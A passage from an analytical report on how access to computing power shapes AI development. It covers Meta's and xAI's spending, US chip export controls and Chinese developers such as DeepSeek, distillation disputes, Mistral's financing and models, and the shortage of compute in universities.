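Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by changing the people in charge. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. It then recruited researchers from competitors with exceptionally large pay packages and put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The reorganisation spread to the rest of the company in 2026, when Meta cut 8,000 jobs and moved 7,000 employees into AI work, according to AI Central.

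The new division's main models are called Muse Spark, and Meta kept the first of them proprietary. In August, however, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) announced two further launches, a consumer AI agent called Muse and a model called Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg described as "our first frontier model". This implies that Muse Spark 1.3 was not a frontier model, even though it ranked so well in September. Most companies use the term less strictly.

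Meta went from an embarrassing release to third place in about seventeen months. Compute alone is a poor explanation for the recovery, because Meta was already spending tens of billions of dollars a year when Llama 4 failed and was not obviously short of money or chips. Compute may still have helped, since Meta kept adding chips throughout. But within about a year it also replaced much of its leadership, hired new researchers and changed how it trained its models. Outsiders can't tell which of these changes mattered most, and quite possibly people inside the company can't either.

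### How Meta pays for it

In July 2026, Meta planned to double its computing capacity to 7 gigawatts that year and double it again in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta cash flow craters as Zuckerberg doubles down on AI spending* (2026). Advertising has to pay for nearly all of this because Meta, unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has no large cloud business to share the cost of its data centres.

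Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later, when its operations brought in $32.8 billion and it spent $34.9 billion on capital projects. Operating income also fell that quarter, by 37%, but mostly because of a $9.9 billion charge for settling lawsuits about teenagers' mental health.

The fourth quarter should be worse. Fitzgerald counts $85.8 billion of capital spending by the end of September, so Meta has to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion to meet its guidance for the year. If its operations bring in as much cash as in the third quarter, it will be $16 billion to $26 billion short of covering that spending. Advertising revenue usually rises over the holiday season, which would reduce the gap but is unlikely to close it.

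On 26 October Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, its largest equity fundraising. About $35 billion would come from public offerings of common and preferred stock. Up to $60 billion would come from gradual sales on the market, starting after a new class of non-voting shares begins trading in early 2027. Three chip suppliers, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, were interested in buying up to $5 billion.

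The Straits Times puts Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion, nearly six years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. At the end of September the company had $82.5 billion in cash and securities and $80.9 billion of long-term debt. Some obligations are outside its ordinary capital spending. For example, Meta owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029.

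In October 2025, Zuckerberg said that if Meta built too much computing capacity, it could sell the excess to others. In the "very worst case", he said, Meta would have built a couple of years early and would take some losses while it grew into the capacity, according to Mint's *Meta could get left behind in the AI arms race*. This fallback works only if other companies still want the capacity or Meta has enough cash to wait.

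Meta has already had a chance to take the first option. Amodei phoned Wang in 2026 to ask for capacity, and by July the two companies were reportedly discussing a lease worth up to $10 billion over two years. Meta later decided not to supply Anthropic for the time being. It had more use for its chips than SpaceX did, because it had 3.6 billion daily users and a new agent to serve. Muse is expensive to run, and Meta expects to need a tenfold improvement in cost efficiency over the next year before the product can be profitable at scale.

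### What money for chips could not replace

Large capacity helped both companies. xAI used its chips to train Grok 4, which still has the highest published estimate of training compute, and reached the leading group within a few years. Meta was able to try again after the Llama 4 generation failed, whereas a start-up without chips would probably have had to stop after a similar reception.

But both companies also spent heavily on things other than computing capacity. In April 2026 SpaceX acquired an option to buy Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, for $60 billion in shares, and it has since completed the purchase. SpaceX said in its prospectus that records of how programmers work with Cursor would help it train Grok. The price was more than twice what its AI business had spent on capital projects up to March. The $60 billion bought Cursor's staff, customers and revenue as well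 as the data, but the purchase still suggests that SpaceX did not think chips were the only thing holding Grok back.

Musk gave a similar explanation in August, when he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after more training on a large collection of SpaceX's own data. Grok 4.6 came out only five weeks after Grok 4.5, too soon for new data centres to explain much of the five-point gain. Better data or training methods are more likely explanations, although SpaceX could also have given Grok 4.6 a larger share of the chips it already had.

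Kimi K3 scored above both Grok and Muse Spark in July, which makes it harder to say how much capacity a developer needs. However, followers can learn from the leaders' models, and Kimi K3 did much worse than the best closed models in the British and American security tests. The evidence that a developer needs a very large fleet to lead is therefore stronger than the evidence that it needs one to come close.

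Two companies are too few to separate the effects of compute, staff, data and training methods, especially because xAI and Meta each changed all four at once. A better test would compare similar teams with different numbers of chips, or follow one team before and after a large delivery. Laboratories run such experiments internally but rarely publish them.

Amazon and Microsoft provide another rough check. Both expected to spend more than Meta on capital projects in 2026, and both train their own models, but neither was among the top seven laboratories in September. This may be because they rent so much of their capacity to customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

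## DeepSeek and other Chinese developers under export controls

xAI and Meta had plenty of computing capacity before they had a competitive model. Chinese developers have had the opposite problem, releasing strong models while the United States restricted their supply of chips. The US export controls are the nearest thing to an outside test of what happens when compute is scarce, because the shortage came from a government's decision and not from the developers' own forecasts.

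Export controls are a messy test of how compute availability affects who can train frontier models, because Chinese companies have bought weaker chips legally, obtained smuggled ones, rented others abroad and trained on the outputs of American models.

### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, of October 2022, covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that it could still sell to China. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), amended the rule. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new test dropped link speed and used performance density, which is computing speed relative to chip size. The amended rule covered the H800, so Nvidia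 designed a much slower chip for China, the H20.

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences needed for the fastest AI chips | Nvidia sold China the H800 |
| October 2023 | Stricter test, which caught the H800 | Nvidia sold China the H20 |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory added | Chinese chipmakers had to find other memory |
| April 2025 | H20 blocked | The White House reversed this in the summer, but few H20s sold |
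| January 2026 | H200 allowed case by case | Nvidia sold some, then stopped in November |
| November 2026 | Licences needed to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies from data centres abroad | Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one |

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the memory rule. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reports that Nvidia earned only about $50 million from the H20 in a quarter after the chip's return, and that Beijing was steering state bodies away from Nvidia.

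The H200 decision, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allowed licences for chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This measure is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same as an H100, so it scores about 15,800. Blackwell chips score around 40,000, which is over the limit. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment.

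Few of these chips reached Chinese data centres. The United States approved ten buyers, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter, according to Reuters reports in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. If the ten buyers had received 10,000 chips each, the average price would have been $24,000 per chip, which is plausible. At that price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $14 billion, so most of them cannot have been part of that quarter's sales.

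On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). A Georgetown University researcher told TechCrunch that China had already refused most deliveries, and this limited the effect of the halt. The Chinese government wants the country's companies to buy domestic chips, so its own policy is responsible for part of China's shortage.

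The November rule on renting matters more. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. The new rule requires a data centre or linked group of data centres to have a licence to provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

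That is about 760 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could repeat the training run for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, in a little over five months. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them more than 50 years. The rule also covers paying a foreign firm to train a model, so Chinese companies cannot avoid the limit that way, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

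The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). That is roughly 6 to 9% of the sales Nvidia forecasts for its 2028 financial year. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, the rule will move chips from Chinese developers to their competitors.

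### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and published the cost of the final training run:

2.788 million H800 chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek's cost estimate for V3 assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek said the estimate left out earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes staff and hardware purchases. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. If each cost $30,000, including its share of the servers, the cluster was worth about $60 million. Final training runs accounted for 12 to 23% of research compute spending at Z.ai and MiniMax. If the share was similar at DeepSeek, the company spent $25 million to $45 million on research compute.

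The $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run can be compared with the $40 million cost of GPT-4's, but not with what OpenAI spends in a year. It was still very little for such a good model.

DeepSeek saved much of the compute by making V3 a "mixture of experts". In an ordinary (dense) model, every parameter helps to process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most of them belong to small blocks called experts. In most layers the model chooses eight of 256 experts for each token and also uses one that is always active. Only 37 billion parameters therefore work on any one token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

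6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, took about twelve times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, yet V3 beat it on most of DeepSeek's own tests. A dense model with all of V3's 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much compute as V3, though it would probably have performed better.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit numbers. This halves the data that chips have to move and, in theory, doubles their speed. Shorter numbers are less precise and the errors can build up, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

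The H800's slow links were a problem for this design because the experts sit on different chips and data has to travel between them. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and had the chips keep calculating while data moved. Based on the total FLOP and chip-hours, the chips averaged about a third of their 16-bit peak, or a sixth of their 8-bit peak. Since most of the calculations used 8-bit numbers, the export version of the chip may still have slowed training considerably.

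### The prediction that demand for chips would fall

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the $6 million training-cost figure became famous. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Many investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips if a leading model cost so little to train.

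Demand for compute rose after DeepSeek released V3, contrary to the prediction that it would fall. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*), and the largest cloud companies spent more than analysts had forecast. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's methods raised demand, because over the same period models improved, AI agents came into use and investors put in much more money. Training methods had also been getting more efficient for years before V3.

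Whether cheaper computing raises total use depends on how strongly customers respond to the price. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a task to 1/k of what it was, and compute is the task's only cost, so the price also falls to 1/k. Let E be the elasticity of demand, which makes the number of tasks grow by a factor of k^E. Each task needs 1/k as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of

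k^E ÷ k = k^(E − 1)

Total chip use rises if the elasticity E is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. After a tenfold saving in the chips needed per task, an elasticity of 0.5 gives about three times as many tasks on a third of the chips, while an elasticity of 1.5 gives about 32 times as many tasks on three times the chips. A rise in total use despite greater efficiency is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

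The paradox is much less likely when compute is a small part of the price. If compute accounts for half the price and the rest goes on staff and sales, a tenfold reduction in compute cuts the price by only 45%. Customers would then have to buy ten times as much just to keep total compute use constant, which requires a price elasticity of demand of almost 4.

How a developer uses a cheaper training method depends on what it needs. A company that only needs a model to sort its emails can keep the saving. OpenAI can't settle for last year's capability if its competitors keep improving, so it has good reason to use the method to train a better model with the same chips.

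### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure how far a Chinese model trails American ones by how long ago an American model first reached the same score. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of many tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier.

| Measured by | What it covers | Lag |
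|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, May 2026 | About 8 months |

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the British figure had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The American agency thought the gap was widening. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the agency probably has a political agenda and that the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap.

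Results since the summer are worse for China. *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 in late November, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Ahmed also reports a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's measure. The lag grows between major Chinese releases, so a measurement from one date is weak evidence of the trend.

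Chinese models have come this close with very little compute in their final training runs. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, and those for the two American models are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
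| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 roughly matched its performance with about 1% of the training compute. Grok 4's training run may have been unusually wasteful, but Kimi K2.5 also used less than a tenth of the compute estimated for GPT-5. Ordinary progress in training methods is too slow to explain savings that large in a few months, so Chinese developers probably had other help.

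### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, grew from $5.8 billion in 2022 to $17.1 billion in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable. China's share of Nvidia's sales fell, but Chinese companies still bought more hardware each year, and chips bought before a ban keep working after it. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s more than a year after the United States banned their sale to China.

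Smugglers brought about $1 billion of banned chips into China in the few months after April 2025, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek reportedly used some smuggled Nvidia chips to train a later flagship model after Chinese chips, including Huawei's, gave poor results (The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

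Renting abroad gave Chinese companies even more compute. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-east Asia by November 2025. An analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) estimates that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute a year later. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. That increase is about as large as OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, and the November rule puts most of it in doubt.

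The effects began at once. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

Chinese chips cannot fill the gap quickly. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the newest chips. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would help a lot, since they equal about 60% of the overseas capacity, but Beijing has so far preferred to keep them out.

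Critics of the controls argue that they backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion piece from August 2025, pointed out that Z.ai's GLM-4.5 needed only eight H20 chips to run, though training it would have taken far more. The broader argument may still prove right. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on its Ascend chips, and the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)).

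### Training on American models

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model and uses its answers to train another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that many companies do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture.

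ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress analysis of the gap between American and Chinese laboratories. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes.

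The agreement isn't strong evidence, because both steps rest on sparse data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from frontier models are a good starting point for teaching a model to reason, but argues that Chinese progress does not mainly depend on them. Followers can also gain without copying answers, by hiring researchers from the leaders, rebuilding published ideas or waiting for expensive training data to get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release.

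American companies have recently made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has reduced data harvesting by 90 to 99%. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, which is much of what a competitor needs to train a programming agent.

### How much of the gap comes from the controls

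Even if compute explains most of the American lead, export controls may explain only part of the gap in compute. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese start-ups are short of capital as well as chips.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which reportedly spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, the higher price and smaller budgets would give American companies 6.4 times as much compute for the year. With the same budgets but no controls, American companies would still have had four times as much.

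If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months and every doubling is worth the same, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Removing the 60% premium would then have brought Chinese developers forward by only about two months. This estimate probably understates the effect, because some chips were unavailable at any price and investors might have put more money into Chinese laboratories if they could have bought the best hardware. The estimate also applies to the controls before the November rule.

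### Serving and training

Running models for users suffered first, because it takes more chips as the number of users grows. In July 2025, days after releasing Kimi K2, Moonshot acknowledged complaints by posting that the model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW", Mint reports. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model that summer to avoid similar problems.

Chinese developers can partly get around export controls by publishing their models' weights, because companies elsewhere can then run the models on chips the developers can't buy. DeepSeek V4 Pro also cost less to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in five of the seven tests in the American government's assessment. But giving models away brings in little revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they have much less revenue to show lenders when they want to order more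 chips.

By late 2026, reduced access to compute was affecting training. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that it could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model, and said, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba warned that it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. The large companies own data centres in China, but Moonshot rents its training capacity and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that its usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost access to all its overseas providers (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

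One founder says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that companies that build applications have noticed little effect from the export controls, because few of them train their own models.

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date. The rule on renting took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the delay. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed the delay on better safeguards against distillation, and expected the new rule to push the release into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size.

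Chan expects safeguards against distillation to slow post-training, and so the smaller updates between flagships, and limits on rented compute to slow the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, would be due around January 2027 on the old schedule, but Reuters' source expects it nearer the middle of the year. That delay would not show how much the chip rule mattered, because a second person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation have slowed it too.

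## Mistral, start-ups and universities: training with rented, donated or public capacity

In 2026 many start-ups in Paris and San Francisco struggled to find capacity, even though they do not face the export controls that stop Chinese developers from buying many of the chips they want. Universities had already been short of chips for years. Some of these smaller organisations have trained good models on rented, borrowed or public machines, but no public estimate puts any of them near the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4.

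### Longer contracts and larger deposits

Earlier in the AI boom, a start-up could rent a cluster from Amazon without a long commitment. As the largest laboratories took more of the supply, cloud companies began to require multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% of the cost due upfront. Some also ask for a guarantor who will pay if the start-up can't, according to a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 carried by Hindustan Times.

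These terms can matter more than the hourly price. In 2025 a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. If the chips were H100s at $2.74 an hour, the price of completed rentals in mid-October 2026, the run would cost about $480,000. A three-year contract for the same chips would cost $8.6 million. The 30% deposit alone would be $2.6 million, more than five times the cost of the two-month run.

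At 40% utilisation, even that run would use only about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, one two-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Better contract terms would help start-ups adapt existing models or train small ones, but would not give them enough compute to train a frontier model.

Small buyers also face delayed and cancelled data centres. Arcee, a start-up that develops open models, had secured money and computing capacity from an infrastructure partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was delayed. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that suppliers had cancelled announced sites or built much less than they promised. Cohere was valued at $6.8 billion in 2025, so the problem also affected larger start-ups.

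Start-ups also have to forecast demand with very little history. Instinct, which makes an AI assistant, raised $1 billion in September 2026. Its chief executive has said he struggled to decide whether to buy enough compute for 100 million users, since the commitment could ruin the company if those users never came. Other start-ups sign for more capacity than they need because they fear they won't find it later, and some have had to resell the excess. This over-ordering lengthens the wait for everyone, as speculative applications to the Texas grid do.

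Some investors now offer chips along with money. Y Combinator launched a cluster for its start-ups in July 2026, and other venture-capital firms reserve capacity and rent it to the companies they fund, or guarantee those companies' contracts. Sharing works well when companies need chips at different times. Six start-ups that each needed 120 GPUs for two months a year could take turns on one 120-GPU cluster and keep it busy all year.

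A small team at Radical Ventures, another investor, has negotiated billions of dollars of compute deals over five years. The firm sometimes tells suppliers about a start-up before deciding to invest, to make sure capacity will be available. This gives well-connected founders another advantage, because a start-up with a good idea and enough cash may still lose capacity to one whose investor knows the head of a neocloud.

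### What Mistral trained on 4,000 chips

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, trains its main models in its own data centres. Its largest model, Mistral Large 4, took about two months to train on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The company released a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

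Large 4 is a mixture of experts, like DeepSeek-V3. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion work on any one token. (Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives 52 billion active parameters and 3,800 training chips, which makes little difference here.)

Mistral hasn't published Large 4's training compute, but 4,000 chips running for 60 days provide 5.8 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation that is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as GPT-4 and one twenty-fourth of Grok 4. The true figure is probably lower, because that much compute would have let Large 4 process about 70 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as DeepSeek-V3. A more plausible 20% utilisation would give 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 35 trillion tokens. Renting the chips at Nebius's October list price of $8.50 per chip-hour would have cost about $49 million.

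Large 4 is close to the best open-weight models at programming. The scores below come from Mistral, except for GLM-5.3's score on the Coding Agent Index, which comes from Lautier.

| Test | Large 4 | Best open-weight rival shown |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0, on whether a project would accept the code | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, on tasks done by typing commands | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% |
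| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 48% | GLM-5.3, 49% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, on finding and fixing software flaws | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% |

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its leads are one point or less. Franzen also found that an earlier chart, which put the preview first on another programming test, didn't match that test's live leaderboard. Blind comparisons support Mistral's claim better. People who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred Large 4's code to that of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 64% of the time, but preferred it to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time.

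The gap to the leaders is wider outside programming. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives Large 4 a score of 26 on the general Intelligence Index. If that score comes from the version used in September, it is about half of GPT-6 Astra's 53. Lautier reports that Large 4 ranked fifth among open-weight models.

The extra three weeks of training raised the Terminal-Bench score by 13 points but the general index by only one. Mistral seems to have reached the front of the open-weight group in coding by concentrating its limited compute there. That is a sensible choice for a company selling to software teams. The model is also cheap to use, at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens.

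### How Mistral pays for its data centres

In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks, including BNP Paribas and HSBC, for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. The site is designed for 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and 44 megawatts, so the loan comes to about $60,000 a chip. It was the company's first infrastructure debt, according to Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure*; Mistral had previously relied on selling shares. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in a September 2025 funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, according to ChannelNews' *Mistral AI finance son futur datacenter français par un emprunt*. That investment bought about 11% of the company, so the Techzine article is wrong to call ASML the majority shareholder.

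The data centre will both train Mistral's models and serve customers. The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* points out that the debt is risky for a company that is unlikely to make a profit soon. But Mistral has found large customers, including Microsoft, which agreed in July 2026 to use some of Mistral's European GPUs in a deal worth several billion dollars. In September, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

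Mistral has also begun selling computing capacity before building it. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM bought multi-year units of computing from a planned 1-gigawatt expansion. Mistral can show these contracts to lenders, as CoreWeave does, although ASML is also a Mistral shareholder.

Mistral will need those lenders because the expansion would cost more than the company is worth, based on Hargreaves Lansdown's figure of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. The expansion is also more than 20 times the size of the site near Paris.

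| | Mistral | Leading laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised by March 2026 | $2.9 billion | OpenAI $180 billion, Anthropic $59 billion |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | About 35,000 at Bruyères-le-Châtel | OpenAI 1.74 million at the end of 2025 |
| Data-centre capacity | 200 MW planned by the end of 2027 | OpenAI 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 |

The fundraising totals come from CNBC, as reported in XYZ's *Francuski startup AI Mistral zdobył 830 milionów dolarów finansowania dłużnego*. Mistral's September round has since more than doubled its total, but €3 billion would cover Anthropic's compute bill for only about a month at the third-quarter rate.

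With all 13,800 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel and 40% utilisation, Mistral would need about 14 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. With 200 megawatts of similar chips, it would need about three months. So Mistral could match the largest known run of 2025 in 2028 if it stopped serving customers during the run. Selling capacity helps it pay for more chips but leaves fewer for training, a trade-off Google and SpaceX also face.

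Europe's expensive electricity adds little to the cost of running AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put industrial prices at roughly twice the American level. Each of Mistral's chips uses 3.2 kilowatts, including its share of the site's other power use. If European electricity costs 16 cents a kilowatt-hour instead of 8, each chip costs an extra 26 cents an hour to run, about 3% of the $8.50 hourly rental price.

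### How much computing power academics have

Universities once built many of the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, academic laboratories produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 new models with more than a billion parameters in 2022, companies working alone released 16 and universities working alone released one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that by 2024 Epoch AI could not find any notable model from academia.

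*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of academics' computing resources, is now more than two years old. It covered 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several servers. The team recruited respondents through social media, Slack channels and word of mouth, so people frustrated with their equipment may have been more likely to answer.

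Researchers could save money by buying hardware instead of renting it. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long training takes on academic hardware. By tuning the software, they cut the time to train Pythia-1B, a small language model, on four A100s from 41 days to 18. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would still take 170 days on the same chips.

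Later studies with larger samples had similar results. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues surveyed 229 lead authors about 312 papers. Most projects used one to eight GPUs, and the median for accepted papers was four. Of the authors whose survey answers the team could compare with their papers, 46% had used more GPUs than they reported in the papers.

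*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent data, covering 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Although these include work by companies, only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. The median set-up that year had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations a second, equal to four A100s or about one and a quarter H100s, and 14 times the 2020 figure. Over the same five years, fourfold annual growth would have made the largest training runs about a thousand times bigger.

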